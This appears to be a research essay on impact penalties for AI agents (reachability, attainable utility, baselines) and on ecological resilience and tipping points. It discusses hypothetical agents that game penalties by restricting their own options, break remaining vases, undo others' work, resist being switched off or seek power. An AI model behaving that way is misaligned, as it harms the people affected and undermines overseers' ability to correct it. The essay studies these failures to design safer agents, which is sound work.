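Suppose a company installs a new version of its office agent every month for a year. Each version deletes 20 files that staff would have kept, from an archive that began with 1,000. The archive loses 240 files, and the twelve penalties add up to 240. But each monthly review shows a loss of only 20, so every version would pass if the tolerance were 25 files. Later versions also have no reason to restore what earlier ones deleted, and would even be penalised for doing so if the measure counts gains as well as losses.

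The stepwise baseline is closer to personal amnesia, because the same agent was present for the changes that the measure no longer counts. The comparison with human forgetting is loose, since fishers forget because nobody kept good records, while an AI designer usually has the records and chooses a rule that doesn't use them.

Resetting the baseline also lets delayed harm go unpenalized. If a version changes a setting that will delete files next month, its successor's inaction baseline includes the deletions, because they would happen even if the successor did nothing. The successor isn't responsible for them and isn't penalized, and the first version is no longer being penalized. Only a rollout at the end of the first deployment would penalize that version for the deletions.

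### Keeping the older reference

The simplest remedy is to save a copy of the starting state at the first deployment and forecast from there, whichever version is running. In the office example, the final review would then show 240 missing files. Fisheries managers have done something similar. Alleway and colleagues describe how researchers reconstructed snapper catches in eastern Australia going back up to 60 years before the existing assessments began, and managers moved the start of their model back.

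If the archived state also sets the penalty, the agent has a reason to reverse old changes. *Low impact agency* warns that this may cause severe harm, because people may have since made decisions that rely on those changes. An agent that reorganised a customer database a year ago could lower its penalty by restoring the old layout, even though the staff's other software now depends on the new one. The forecast of what would have happened without any agent also becomes less reliable every month. The archived state is therefore more useful as a reference for human reviewers than as part of the reward.

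Vika's proposal to restart the inaction baseline only when the agent earns a task reward would handle both the door and the red light cases. The agent earns the reward at the shop or at point B, so a broken vase or an injured pedestrian counts against it before the baseline restarts. But an agent that earns a reward for every message it answers would restart its baseline with every message, which would bring back most of the creep.

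*Low impact agency* suggests a compromise in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead and compares the whole plan with doing nothing for that period. If the period were long enough to include leaving the house, the agent would have a reason to close the door. It might still undo useful work within that period, and the comparison would miss harm that appears afterwards.

*Low impact agency* also describes a penalty by Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) that equals each change in the agent's distance from the baseline, so it penalizes increases and rewards decreases. If the distance goes from 0 to 3, 5 and then 2, the penalties are 3, 2 and −3, for a total of 2. Without discounting, the total always equals the final distance, so the agent is penalized as much for slow damage as for fast damage, even if effects grow. But if the distance is measured from the inaction baseline, the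 penalty also rewards the agent for putting the rescued vase back on the belt.

A designer could use several baselines at once, but adding their penalties also combines their faults. Suppose the agent loses 0.5 points a step for 15 steps under the inaction baseline if a rescued vase stays off the belt, and loses 0.5 points once under the stepwise baseline if it puts the vase back. With half the weight on each, putting the vase back avoids up to 3.75 points of penalty and adds 0.25, so the agent still does it. It seems better to use the baselines for different purposes. The stepwise penalty could guide the agent during its work, while a person regularly compares the result with the archive and decides what to restore. For this to work, the reviewer needs the time to look and the authority to stop the agent.

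Another commenter on Vika's post suggested comparing both the action and the pause with the present state, so that hitting a pedestrian would count as a large change even when it is the default. Alexander Turner liked the idea but objected that it would make an agent resist being switched off, because a running agent would treat shutdown as a large loss of what it can achieve. Turner suggested replacing the pause with the action a simpler trained policy would take, since that policy might brake at a red light. Someone would then have to make sure the simpler policy was safe.

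### An agent that limits its own future choices

Armstrong also objected that the stepwise baseline makes an agent *time-inconsistent*, meaning that it can prefer to restrict what its future self can do. Normally an agent gains nothing by giving up options in a non-adversarial environment, but it can gain from doing so if its impact penalty depends on what it could have done.

In Armstrong's example, a robot earns a reward r for pressing a blue button eight steps away. The penalty is based on attainable utility for one extra goal, pressing a red button worth p. At n steps from the red button, that goal is worth pγⁿ, and the robot is penalized for every change in this value. Its direct route to the blue button starts seven steps from the red button, comes within three steps of it, and ends seven steps away, so the total penalty is 2p(γ³ − γ⁷).

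Suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for the next 40 turns. It needs to move south to reach the red button, so the block makes that goal almost worthless. The robot is penalized once for this, by p(γ⁷ − γ⁴³), and can then walk to the blue button without further penalty. If γ is 0.9, r is 2 and p is 1, the direct route is worth 0.36 after the penalty and the blocked route 0.39. The robot doesn't need to go south to reach the blue button, and it gives up the option only because keeping it would make the penalty larger. It would do this even at a small loss of reward.

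Armstrong showed that the starting-state and inaction baselines can create the same incentive for an agent to restrict itself, so the objection does not favour them. One reply to the objection was that self-restriction might sometimes be welcome, if an agent gives up some abilities to complete its task. Another was that the inconsistency formally disappears if the state records which moves the robot has blocked, but the reward then explicitly depends on whether the robot has restricted itself, which is still not what the designer wanted.

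A state distance that compared only the positions of objects would avoid the problem in this example, because blocking a move changes nothing on the board. The incentive comes from measuring impact by what the agent can achieve.

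## Reachability as a measure of lost options

Armstrong showed that measures based on what an agent can still achieve can lead it to restrict itself, but these measures also detect irreversible changes that state distance misses. Pushing a box one square across an open floor changes a room about as much as pushing it one square into a corner, but a robot can't get the box back out of the corner.

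### The three formulas

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps an agent following policy π takes to get from x to y, and E is the average over chance events. max_π means the agent follows whichever policy gives the highest result. The discount factor γ is greater than 0 and at most 1, and γ^N counts as 0 if the agent never reaches y.

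With γ = 0.99, a state that the agent can reach with certainty in ten steps has a reachability of 0.90. If the best policy gets there in ten steps half the time and otherwise never does, the reachability is 0.45. With γ = 1, the time taken doesn't matter, and reachability is the highest probability of ever arriving.

The *unreachability* penalty depends on how hard it is to get from the current state s to the baseline b:

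d_UR(s; b) = 1 − R(s; b)

Unlike state distance, it depends on whether the agent can reverse a change. With γ = 0.99, a change that takes ten steps to undo scores 0.10, and one that the agent can never undo scores 1. But 1 is the maximum, so the measure can't distinguish a small permanent loss from a large one. *Relative reachability* does this by looking at every state the agent might want to reach:

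d_RR(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

S is the set of all states, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over each state y in S. Each term is how much reachability of y the agent has lost compared with the baseline, with any gain counted as zero.

*Attainable utility* replaces the states with goals:

d_AU(s; b) = (1/m) Σ_i |V_i(b) − V_i(s)|

The designer picks m auxiliary reward functions, which are goals the agent doesn't pursue. V_i(s) is the most reward i the agent could collect starting from s. If there is one auxiliary reward for each state, and the agent receives a reward of 1 when it first arrives there, V_i is the same as reachability. Attainable utility is therefore more general, and the designer can use a handful of goals instead of every state. The vertical bars make gains count as well as losses, so the penalty also rises when the agent becomes more powerful.

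### Four vases

Imagine a room with four vases that nobody can mend. Each is whole or broken, which gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations, and an agent that starts with all four whole can reach every one of them. Each breakage halves the number it can still reach. If we ignore travel time and the agent's position, and use the intact room as the baseline, the scores are:

| Vases broken | Configurations still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Increase from the last breakage |
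| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.0625 |

Unreachability is 1 whether the agent breaks one vase or four. Relative reachability distinguishes the two cases, because breaking one vase makes 8 of the 16 configurations unreachable and breaking all four makes 15 unreachable.

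The last column also gives the penalty for each breakage under the stepwise inaction baseline, because that baseline already includes the earlier damage. The penalty for breaking the fourth vase is an eighth of the penalty for breaking the first, although the fourth is the only one left. If breaking a vase gains the agent 0.1 in reward and β is 1, the agent will leave the vases alone when all four are intact but will break the last one if somebody else has broken the other three.

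An agent that plans ahead has a further incentive to break vases. If it gains 0.25 for each vase it breaks, breaking one leaves it 0.25 worse off after the penalty, but breaking all four leaves it 0.06 better off, so its best plan is to break them all. With a hundred vases, breaking the first adds a penalty of 0.5, and breaking the other 99 adds less than that in total. These results follow from the formula, not from an experiment. They suggest that relative reachability would give little protection to the last few ponds in a drained landscape.

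Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. Weights could give breaking the last vase the largest penalty, but somebody would first have to decide that it matters most. Computing the exact sum is also impractical for large environments because it requires the reachability between every pair of states. Just 40 objects with two conditions each have about a trillion configurations. A practical version would use a smaller set of representative states, which somebody would have to choose.

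### The box experiment

Krakovna and colleagues compared the measures in a grid world where a box blocks the agent's way. The agent earns 50 points for reaching its goal and loses 1 for each move. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right and can later push it back. But after pushing it back, the agent is on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state after either path.

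Unreachability was therefore at its maximum on both paths. The agent took the short one and got the box stuck, as it did with no penalty. With relative reachability or attainable utility, it took the longer path. These results were the same for all three baselines, which is good evidence that the deviation measure caused the failure.

The test was easy because nothing in the grid moved unless the agent moved it. The grid was also small enough for the program to update its reachability estimates for all affected pairs of states after every move.

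### Attainable utility in SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tried attainable utility on the much larger boards of SafeLife. They compared each action with doing nothing at the same moment, so the agent received

task reward − (λ/m) Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Q_i(s, a) is the most auxiliary reward of kind i that the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, as β does elsewhere. They didn't choose a meaningful auxiliary goal but generated one automatically:

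1. The agent moves at random for 100,000 steps and records what it sees.
2. A neural network learns to compress each view into a single number. That number becomes the only auxiliary reward, so m = 1.
3. For a million steps, a second network learns how much of this reward the agent could collect after each action.
4. The agent trains on its real task for 3.9 million steps, while λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

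The comparison agent trained with the same algorithm but no penalty. Side effects were damage to green patterns, scored by earth-mover distance:

| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Create grey cells, fewer green patterns | Higher | 27.8% |
| Create grey cells, more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
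| Create grey cells, with random growth | 111% | 39% |

The last task is the most relevant to drifting systems because its boards contain spawners. The agent trained first on boards without spawners, then on boards with them. It finished with 11% more reward than the unpenalised agent, did less than half the damage, and took 67% as many steps. A cruder version, which used a random formula instead of the compression network, earned the same reward and cut side effects by 48%.

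The stepwise baseline probably helped, since new yellow cells appear whether or not the agent acts. But the side-effect score covers only green patterns, so it doesn't show whether the agent left the yellow growth alone. The state-distance agents in Wainwright and Eckersley's tests had destroyed that growth. Turner and colleagues also tested their agents on the training boards.

It isn't clear why one arbitrary goal worked so well. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve, so a penalty based on almost any goal will discourage the damage. If so, using more goals should work at least as well, but agents with four or eight goals did poorly. The penalty may also have helped the agent learn the task, which would explain the higher reward. When the researchers raised the final value of λ well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving.

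The measure provably limits the penalty for changes that the agent can quickly undo. If the agent can with certainty get from either of two states to the other within k steps, and each auxiliary reward is between 0 and 1, then no auxiliary value can differ between the two states by more than (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.97, as in these experiments, the limit is 1 for a change that the agent can undo in one step, while a permanent change could alter the value by up to 33. The agents could therefore move crates around with little penalty, whereas a state-distance penalty discouraged it.

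### Where these measures stand now

The box and SafeLife experiments are no longer recent, and nobody appears to have computed either measure exactly for an agent working in the real world. Osogami (2025) argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that impact measures apply only to relatively simple environments such as grid worlds, because they require observing the state. Osogami would instead limit how many consecutive actions an agent may take without supervision. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes attainable utility as one of five ranked objectives, in a form that uses the agent's beliefs about the state. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) keep the form of the penalty for language-model agents but replace the auxiliary values with scores from a group of overseers.

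Other recent work assesses one action at a time. In classical planning, an action is reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the initial state. *POLAR* (2026) turns this yes-or-no test into a graded score derived from a formal description of how tools and objects are related.

Estimating reachability from observation is still difficult. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested whether vision-language models could detect from camera images that a robot had reached a state it couldn't recover from. Asking the models directly barely worked. A small classifier trained on a model's internal features was accurate, but such classifiers failed on structurally different kinds of task.

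### When no state comes back

A system that changes by itself rarely returns to exactly the same state. Suppose a meadow has 40 patches, each covered by grass, shrubs or trees, giving about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ possible configurations. Even if the meadow jumped to a random configuration every day, it would return to any particular one only once in 3.3 × 10¹⁶ years on average. A gardener could restore a configuration sooner, but would still have to wait for any missing trees to mature.

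If we use the starting state as the baseline, the agent can therefore almost never get back to it, whatever it does. Unreachability stays at 1, as it did in the sushi restaurant.

An inaction baseline corrects for drift, but the state description can still be too detailed. Suppose a gardening robot can either step on the grass or uproot an oak, and the state records every blade of grass. If left alone, the meadow could develop into 1,000 exact states. After a footprint, it could develop into 1,000 others, but none of the original 1,000 would be reachable. Uprooting the oak has the same effect. Relative reachability then penalizes both actions equally, because it counts the lost states without considering how similar their replacements are. Attainable utility can do better if its goals are coarse. For example, the goal of having shade in July would still be achievable after the footprint but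 not after the loss of the oak.

Lake ecologists have dealt with this by asking whether a lake can recover a property instead of an exact state. Their usual example is *eutrophication*, in which too many nutrients turn clear water cloudy with algae. *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience* (Martin, 2004) measures a lake's resilience by the cost of restoring the desired property after a disturbance.

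*Extending the viability theory framework of resilience to uncertain dynamics* allows for chance events. The modeller first chooses a set of acceptable states. Some of these are robust, meaning that the lake has a high probability of staying in the set for a long time. The *probability of resilience* is then the highest probability, under the best management strategy, of getting the lake to a robust state before a deadline. This is close to undiscounted reachability with a region as the target. It is stricter in one way, because a lake that clears for a week and then clouds over again has not recovered. (How well a lake recovers without management is a separate question.)

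Measuring the reachability of a region of states is useful even if no exact state ever recurs. Suppose a treatment has a 30% chance each year of clearing a cloudy lake for good. The probability of success within five years is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83. If an agent's work upstream lowers the annual chance to 10%, the five-year probability falls to 0.41. The reachability of a clear lake has dropped by 0.42, although nobody could have restored the lake's exact former state in either case.

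Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) apply a similar test to computer functions in *Lost in Recovery*. They count a computer as restored if the same later actions produce the same outcomes as before. They take a successful run, push the agent off course partway through, and let it try to recover. They then replay the rest of the original actions and check whether the task still succeeds. The screen must also match, but a matching screen isn't enough, because a hidden configuration file may have changed. The test would miss damage to a file that is neither visible nor needed for the task.

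Their results also point to a weakness in the definition of reachability. It assumes that the agent acts as well as possible, so a state may count as reachable even though the agent would hardly ever return to it in practice. Without instructions to go back, even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 seldom restored an earlier state, and the best open model did so less than 1% of the time. Separate instructions to recover raised success rates by about 18 percentage points on average.

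### Who draws the regions

Once regions replace exact states, whoever draws them largely decides what damage costs. The room with four vases shows how much difference this makes. The table gives the cost of each successive breakage under relative reachability with a stepwise baseline:

| What counts as a separate region | First vase | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the 16 configurations | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
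| The number of whole vases (5 regions) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| At least one whole vase, or none (2 regions) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Grouping the configurations by the number of unbroken vases removes the discount for repeated damage. It also treats the vases as interchangeable, which would be wrong if one were an heirloom. With only two regions, the agent can break any three vases without a penalty.

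In ecology, the regions come from several sources. European law sets five classes of water quality. Sánchez-Pinillos and colleagues used a clustering program to group similar histories into dynamic regimes, although somebody still has to choose the similarity measure. A designer could borrow either approach, but an agent would then have no reason to avoid harm that leaves the system in the same region. If the only goal is clear water, for example, the agent could remove half the fish as long as the water stayed clear.

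People who classify the actions of software agents face the same choice. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action compensable if nobody can reverse it exactly but a further action can leave the world in an acceptable state. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) use five classes, including one for exact restoration and one for restoration with a limited difference that the agent's principal accepts. The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts.

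In one test, deleting a newly created database table left behind an empty internal table, a difference few users would care about. In other tests, restoring the exact starting state did harm by erasing work a colleague had added since the agent's change. A measure that rewards return to an exact state would favour that erasure. But a difference that the principal accepts may still matter to the colleague, who has no say in how it is classified.

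Even the people who design such a scheme may not apply it consistently. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 software tools with an AI's help. When Sufi later reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the draft. Some differences came from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders would see the change. We can't tell from one reviewer how often independent experts would disagree, but better measurement alone would not settle such differences, because they concern where the boundaries lie.

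### Whose options count

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that relative reachability and attainable utility describe what the agent can do, while the people affected care about what they themselves can do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises the same objection and would require the agent to respect a limit on harm to the people in its care before pursuing any other goal.

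In a comment on Vika's post, Alexander Turner agreed that if an agent breaks vases on the other side of the planet, the loss will never show up in its attainable utility. Turner and colleagues also list distant effects as an open problem in their SafeLife work, where the auxiliary reward depended only on the 25-by-25-cell window that the agent could see.

The objection is weaker against the exact form of relative reachability. A complete description of the world includes the distant vase, so breaking it makes every state in which that vase is intact unreachable, even if the agent would never have gone near it. But nobody can compute the exact form for the whole world. If a designer chose representative states from what the agent observes, those states would again leave out the vase.

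In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) explains why an agent's own options might still be worth preserving. Designers often give an agent the wrong goal at first and correct it later. Correcting a factory robot's goal doesn't help if the robot has already broken the equipment it needs for the new one. An agent that can still pursue many randomly chosen goals will probably be able to pursue the right one when it learns what that is. This is a good reason to avoid damage that would hinder the agent's later work, but it doesn't cover harm to people whose interests would never become part of that work.

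Turner also replies that impact measures have two purposes, preventing side effects such as broken vases and preventing an agent from seizing power, and that the second is more important. An agent that gains power becomes better able to achieve goals, so its own options are the right thing to measure for the second purpose. Turner thinks this could work without telling the agent what people value, but that fully preventing ordinary side effects would require telling it.

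Vika was more hopeful that counting options could rank ordinary harms, because hitting a pedestrian removes more options than making a pigeon fly away. Another commenter, Koen Holtman, doubted that counting options could capture people's detailed views on the lives of humans, cats and pigeons. Vika agreed that impact measures would probably need some information about meaning, but thought an agent might learn it by observing how people have arranged the world. The designer could then include that information in the weights for different states or goals.

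Heitzig and Potham propose measuring human options directly. They define a goal as a set of states, so their measure uses regions from the start. For a person h in state s, the score is

I_h(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ

C_g(s) is the probability that the person attains goal g, discounted for delay, according to a model of how people behave. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 (the suggested value is 2), so the measure favours reliable options. With ζ = 2 and ignoring delay, two goals that the person can certainly attain give log₂ 2 = 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

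The logarithm also keeps later damage from counting less than earlier damage. If a person can bring about any of the 16 vase configurations, the score is 4 bits, and each breakage lowers it by 1 bit. When Heitzig and Potham combine the scores of several people, they give more weight to those with less power, so an agent can't easily make up for one person's loss by helping somebody who is already powerful.

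Their proposal is theoretical so far, and it needs a model of how people would act for every goal they might have. It also counts how many goals a person can attain, regardless of which ones they are. Krakovna and colleagues found the same fault in *empowerment*, an older measure of how much control an agent has over its future. If an agent replaced the sushi on the conveyor belt with a vase, empowerment could stay the same. Similarly, an agent that took away a person's garden and provided an equally versatile workshop could leave that person's score unchanged.

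## Resilience as a measure of lost capacity to recover

Reachability depends on what an agent could restore if it acted as well as possible. Nobody makes that effort for most ponds, forests and reefs, which recover from storms and fires by themselves or not at all. An agent can weaken this ability to recover while changing little that anyone would notice, and the harm appears only in the next storm. Ecologists call this ability *resilience*, but they have used the word in two ways that can give opposite answers.

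### Resistance, speed of return and size of shock

Suppose a drought hits two meadows that each have 100 units of grass. One falls to 60 and grows back within a year. The other falls only to 90 but takes ten years to recover. The second meadow has more *resistance*, meaning that a given disturbance changes it less, while the first has a higher *speed of return*. We can't tell from either property how severe a drought each meadow can absorb before it becomes bare ground that stays bare.

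Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, used "stability" for how quickly a system returns after a disturbance and "resilience" for its ability to absorb shocks. The main example was the spruce budworm, an insect that had broken out six times in the forests of eastern Canada since the early 1700s and was very rare in between. Each outbreak kills much of the mature balsam fir, making room for spruce and birch that the fir would otherwise crowd out. Young fir then grow back. The system has low stability because the budworm's numbers swing enormously, but it is resilient because the same mixture of trees and insects has persisted for centuries.

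Other ecologists, including Stuart Pimm, used "resilience" for the speed of return. Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, named the two meanings separately. *Engineering resilience* covers resistance and speed of return near a steady state, and *ecological resilience* is the size of shock a system can take before it changes into something else.

Management that helps production can make an ecosystem less resilient. In the dry grasslands of eastern and southern Africa, wild herds used to graze an area hard and then move on, which kept a balance between productive grasses and deep-rooted ones that survive drought. Ranchers replaced the herds with cattle that graze moderately all the time. The productive grasses took over and the land yielded more, but a drought that the old mixture would have survived could now turn it into shrubland. Canadian foresters sprayed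 against budworm in the 1950s and 1960s, which protected the pulp mills for a while but left the forest open to a worse outbreak than any before it.

Holling concludes that reducing a living system's variability inevitably reduces its resilience. The evidence that this is inevitable is thin, since it rests partly on a comparison of the body temperatures that very different animals can survive. But the grassland and budworm cases still add to the worry about state distance, because an agent that suppresses natural fluctuations to lower its penalty may also weaken the system.

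### Two stable states in one lake

Ecological resilience matters most where a system has two or more conditions that each maintain themselves. Shallow lakes are the textbook case, and *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes their feedbacks. In a clear lake, underwater plants hold the sediment down and take up nutrients. In a turbid lake, clouded by algae and mud, too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow, so fish and waves stir up the bare sediment. The fish also eat most of the tiny animals that would graze on the algae, because those animals have no plants to hide in.

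Each condition therefore has a basin of attraction. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, picture it as a valley with a ball at the bottom. A small push rolls the ball up the side and it rolls back, but a large one sends it over the hill into the next valley. Pollution can make the valley smaller without moving the ball much. Their minimal model of such a lake, with its constants set to simple values, is

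dx/dt = a − x + x⁸/(1 + x⁸)

Here x is the amount of nutrients held in algae, which make the water cloudy, and dx/dt is how fast x changes. Nutrients flow in at rate a, and the term −x is the rate at which they leave the water. The last term is the rate of recycling within the lake, which is close to 0 when x is small and rises steeply towards 1 as x passes 1.

The lake is in balance wherever dx/dt is zero. With a = 0.5, one such point is x = 1, because 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0. This one is a tipping threshold. Just below it x falls, and just above it x rises. Solving for the other points gives the following values, where the return rate is the share of a small displacement that the lake loses per unit of time:

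| | a = 0.5 | a = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear state | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Tipping threshold | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Turbid state | 1.45 | 1.57 |
| Margin between clear state and threshold | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Return rate near the clear state | 0.93 | 0.72 |

Suppose a storm washes in enough nutrients to raise x by 0.4. At a = 0.5, x rises to 0.90, which is below the threshold, and the lake clears again. At a = 0.6, x rises to 1.02, which is above the threshold, and the lake continues to the turbid state.

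Measuring only the lake's state before the storm would have shown that the extra inflow raised x by 0.12, but not that the safety margin had shrunk by 44%. State distance barely reflects this loss because most of it comes from the threshold moving down and the lake sitting closer to it, and the threshold is not part of the lake's present state.

The model also shows why the damage is hard to undo. When the inflow a rises above 0.66, the clear state disappears and the lake turns turbid even without a storm. The clear water returns only when the inflow falls below 0.39, because the turbid state remains stable until then. Ecologists call this dependence on history *hysteresis*. In Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, underwater plants collapsed as phosphorus rose in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and returned only when the concentration was much lower than it had been at the collapse.

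A temporary intervention is sometimes enough to restore a lake. At a = 0.5, a turbid lake pushed from 1.45 to just below 1.00 will then clear by itself. Scheffer and colleagues describe whole-lake experiments that did this by removing most of the fish for a time, a "shock therapy" that works if the nutrient level is not too high.

Caribbean coral reefs lost resilience in the same hidden way. Fishing removed the large fish and then the smaller ones that eat algae, and one species of sea urchin multiplied and took over the grazing. When a hurricane damaged the reefs in 1981, the urchins kept the algae down and coral began to recolonise the gaps. Then a disease killed most of the urchins, and algae overgrew the reefs. A survey of coral cover before the disease would not have shown that the reefs depended on a single species.

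### How many lakes behave like the model

*Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* (Davidson, Sayer and colleagues, 2023) poses a serious challenge to the two-state account of lakes, using data from 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States. If lakes with the same nutrients can be either clear or turbid, then averaging several years of data should smooth out the noise and leave two distinct groups. No second group appeared among the 99 lakes with five years of data. Instead, phosphorus explained more of the variation in chlorophyll (the green pigment in algae) after averaging, with 70% explained in single years and 83% in five-year averages.

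This is good evidence that a typical shallow lake responds to nutrients gradually over several years, but weaker evidence about any particular lake. Davidson and colleagues also simulated lakes that occasionally entered a second, unstable state, and found much the same pattern as in lakes with only one state. A designer can't assume that a system does or doesn't have a tipping threshold.

### Slowing recovery as a warning

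Ecologists cannot directly observe a threshold while a system is still far from it, so they have looked for indirect signs. In the lake model, the return rate falls as the margin shrinks, an effect called *critical slowing down*. Weather constantly disturbs a lake, so researchers can estimate the return rate without disturbing the lake themselves. When recovery is slow, more of each disturbance remains at the next measurement. Successive measurements are then more alike (higher *autocorrelation*), and the effects of the disturbances accumulate, which raises the variance.

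When small random pushes of constant strength disturb the system, the autocorrelation over one unit of time is e^(−return rate), and the variance is proportional to 1/(return rate). Raising a from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the return rate, which raises the autocorrelation from 0.39 to 0.48 and the variance by 29%.

Changes of that size are easy to miss. With one measurement per unit of time, the rise in autocorrelation reaches two standard errors only after about 770 measurements at each level of inflow. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) gives 30 to 50 observations as the minimum for a usable estimate. With 50 at each level, the rise would be about half a standard error, even though the lake has lost 44% of its margin.

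The return rate also describes recovery only near the stable state. *Return times and resilience* distinguishes slow recovery there from slow recovery near the threshold, and warns that people who take the first as a guide to the second may see no need for precautions. In the lake model at a = 0.5, a tiny displacement halves in 0.74 units of time. A displacement of 0.4 takes 1.42 because it starts close to the threshold, and a displacement of 0.5 never halves.

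In the best field test, reported in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Carpenter, Cole and colleagues set out to shift a whole lake from dominance by small plankton-eating fish to dominance by largemouth bass, which eat other fish. The lake had 39 adult bass. The researchers added 12 more in 2008 and 30 in 2009, and the bass then bred in large numbers. A neighbouring lake that bass already dominated served as the control. Floating sensors measured chlorophyll every five minutes for three summers.

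During 2009 and early 2010, chlorophyll in the manipulated lake at times varied far more than in the control, and its return rate fell close to zero. By mid-August 2010, the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of plankton, so the warning signs had appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

However, the food web was already reorganising when the signals appeared, and the experiment did not test whether anyone could still have stopped the change. Carpenter and colleagues say that they created ideal conditions: they pushed the lake slowly, sampled it very often and had a control lake under the same weather.

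Ordinary monitoring gives much worse results. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, studied plant and animal plankton in nine lakes, which gave 18 cases. Only four fitted the pattern of tipping between two stable states, and that classification was a best guess. Although they prepared the data in the way that most improved predictions for the lakes that tipped, most indicators did no better than chance. The best method, which combined several kinds of plankton, was right 59% of the time with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, but both uncertainty ranges included 50%.

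One machine-learning model, EWSNet, gave a warning for 92% of the monthly records that led to a tipping point, but also for 80% of those that did not. The data had 44 records that led to tipping and 242 that did not, so only about 17% of the warnings would be correct, compared with 15% if the model gave a warning every time. A version with rescaled training data gave too few warnings and caught only 12% of the tipping points. *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts* found similarly mixed results in the Baltic Sea, where some indicators gave a clear warning of a sudden change and others gave little or none.

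Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes attribute many of the failures to how systems tip. Recovery slows when gradually changing conditions weaken the stable state. It may not slow when a chance fluctuation or a single large shock pushes the system over the threshold, or when conditions change too fast for the system to keep up. Most documented coral losses come from shocks such as marine heatwaves, so a reef may collapse without warning. In some models, recovery even speeds up before a collapse.

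Rising variance can also be a false alarm. If more variable weather pushes the model lake about 14% harder, the variance rises by roughly the same 29%, although the lake has lost no resilience. Replacing a sensor can have a similar effect.

*Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based resilience indicators* (Liu, Morr and colleagues, 2026) proves that a formula ties the estimates of variance and autocorrelation together in any record without gaps, even a series of random numbers. How well the two agree depends mainly on the first data point, so their agreement is not good evidence that both are sound, though researchers sometimes treat it that way. Missing values weaken the agreement, and outliers lower the autocorrelation, which makes a system look more resilient than it is.

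The theory is sound for systems that tip the way the lake model does, but the record does not support using these signals alone to trigger an automatic penalty. An agent penalized for every false alarm would learn mostly from noise.

### Recovery unaided and recovery with help

Resilience describes what a system regains by itself, while reachability describes what a capable agent could restore. Either can be high when the other is low.

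Suppose an agent reroutes some drains and raises a lake's nutrient inflow from 0.5 to 0.6. The water is still clear. If it turned turbid, a capable agent could reduce the inflow and remove the fish, so the clear state is as reachable as before, at least if we ignore the time and cost. A reachability measure would therefore miss the harm. A resilience measure would detect it, because the lake can no longer recover on its own from some storms. Suppose each year has a 10% chance of a storm that adds 0.4, and nobody steps in. At the old inflow, the lake recovers from every such storm. At the new one, the first storm turns it turbid, so the chance that it is still clear after ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

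Suppose a lake turned turbid long ago, but its managers could still restore it by opening a sluice, lowering the water and netting the fish. An agent then removes the sluice for scrap. The lake would not clear by itself with or without the sluice, so its unaided recovery is zero before and after the removal. Only reachability falls, because the managers can no longer restore the lake this way.

Both kinds of recovery also occur in offices. Disabling a program that repairs damaged files every night reduces resilience, even if the staff could repair the files by hand. Destroying a backup that someone would have to restore by hand reduces reachability but not resilience, because the files would not have recovered without help.

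Unaided recovery is also what separates SafeLife's robust yellow patterns from its fragile green ones.

### A penalty on lost recovery capacity

No published impact measure appears to penalise lost resilience directly. The formula below is an untested proposal based on the ecological definitions.

The designer first chooses a region K of acceptable states, a list of n shocks and a recovery time T. Let q_z(s) be the probability that the system, after shock z strikes it in state s, is back in K at time T if the agent does nothing. The state s has to include conditions such as the nutrient inflow as well as the cloudiness of the water. With b as the baseline state, the deviation measure is

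d(s; b) = (1/n) Σ_z max(q_z(b) − q_z(s), 0)

To calculate it, a program would:

1. copy the present state and the state that the inaction baseline predicts for the same moment;
2. apply the same shock to both copies;
3. run both forward for time T with the agent idle, many times over;
4. count how often each copy ends up in K, and repeat for every shock on the list.

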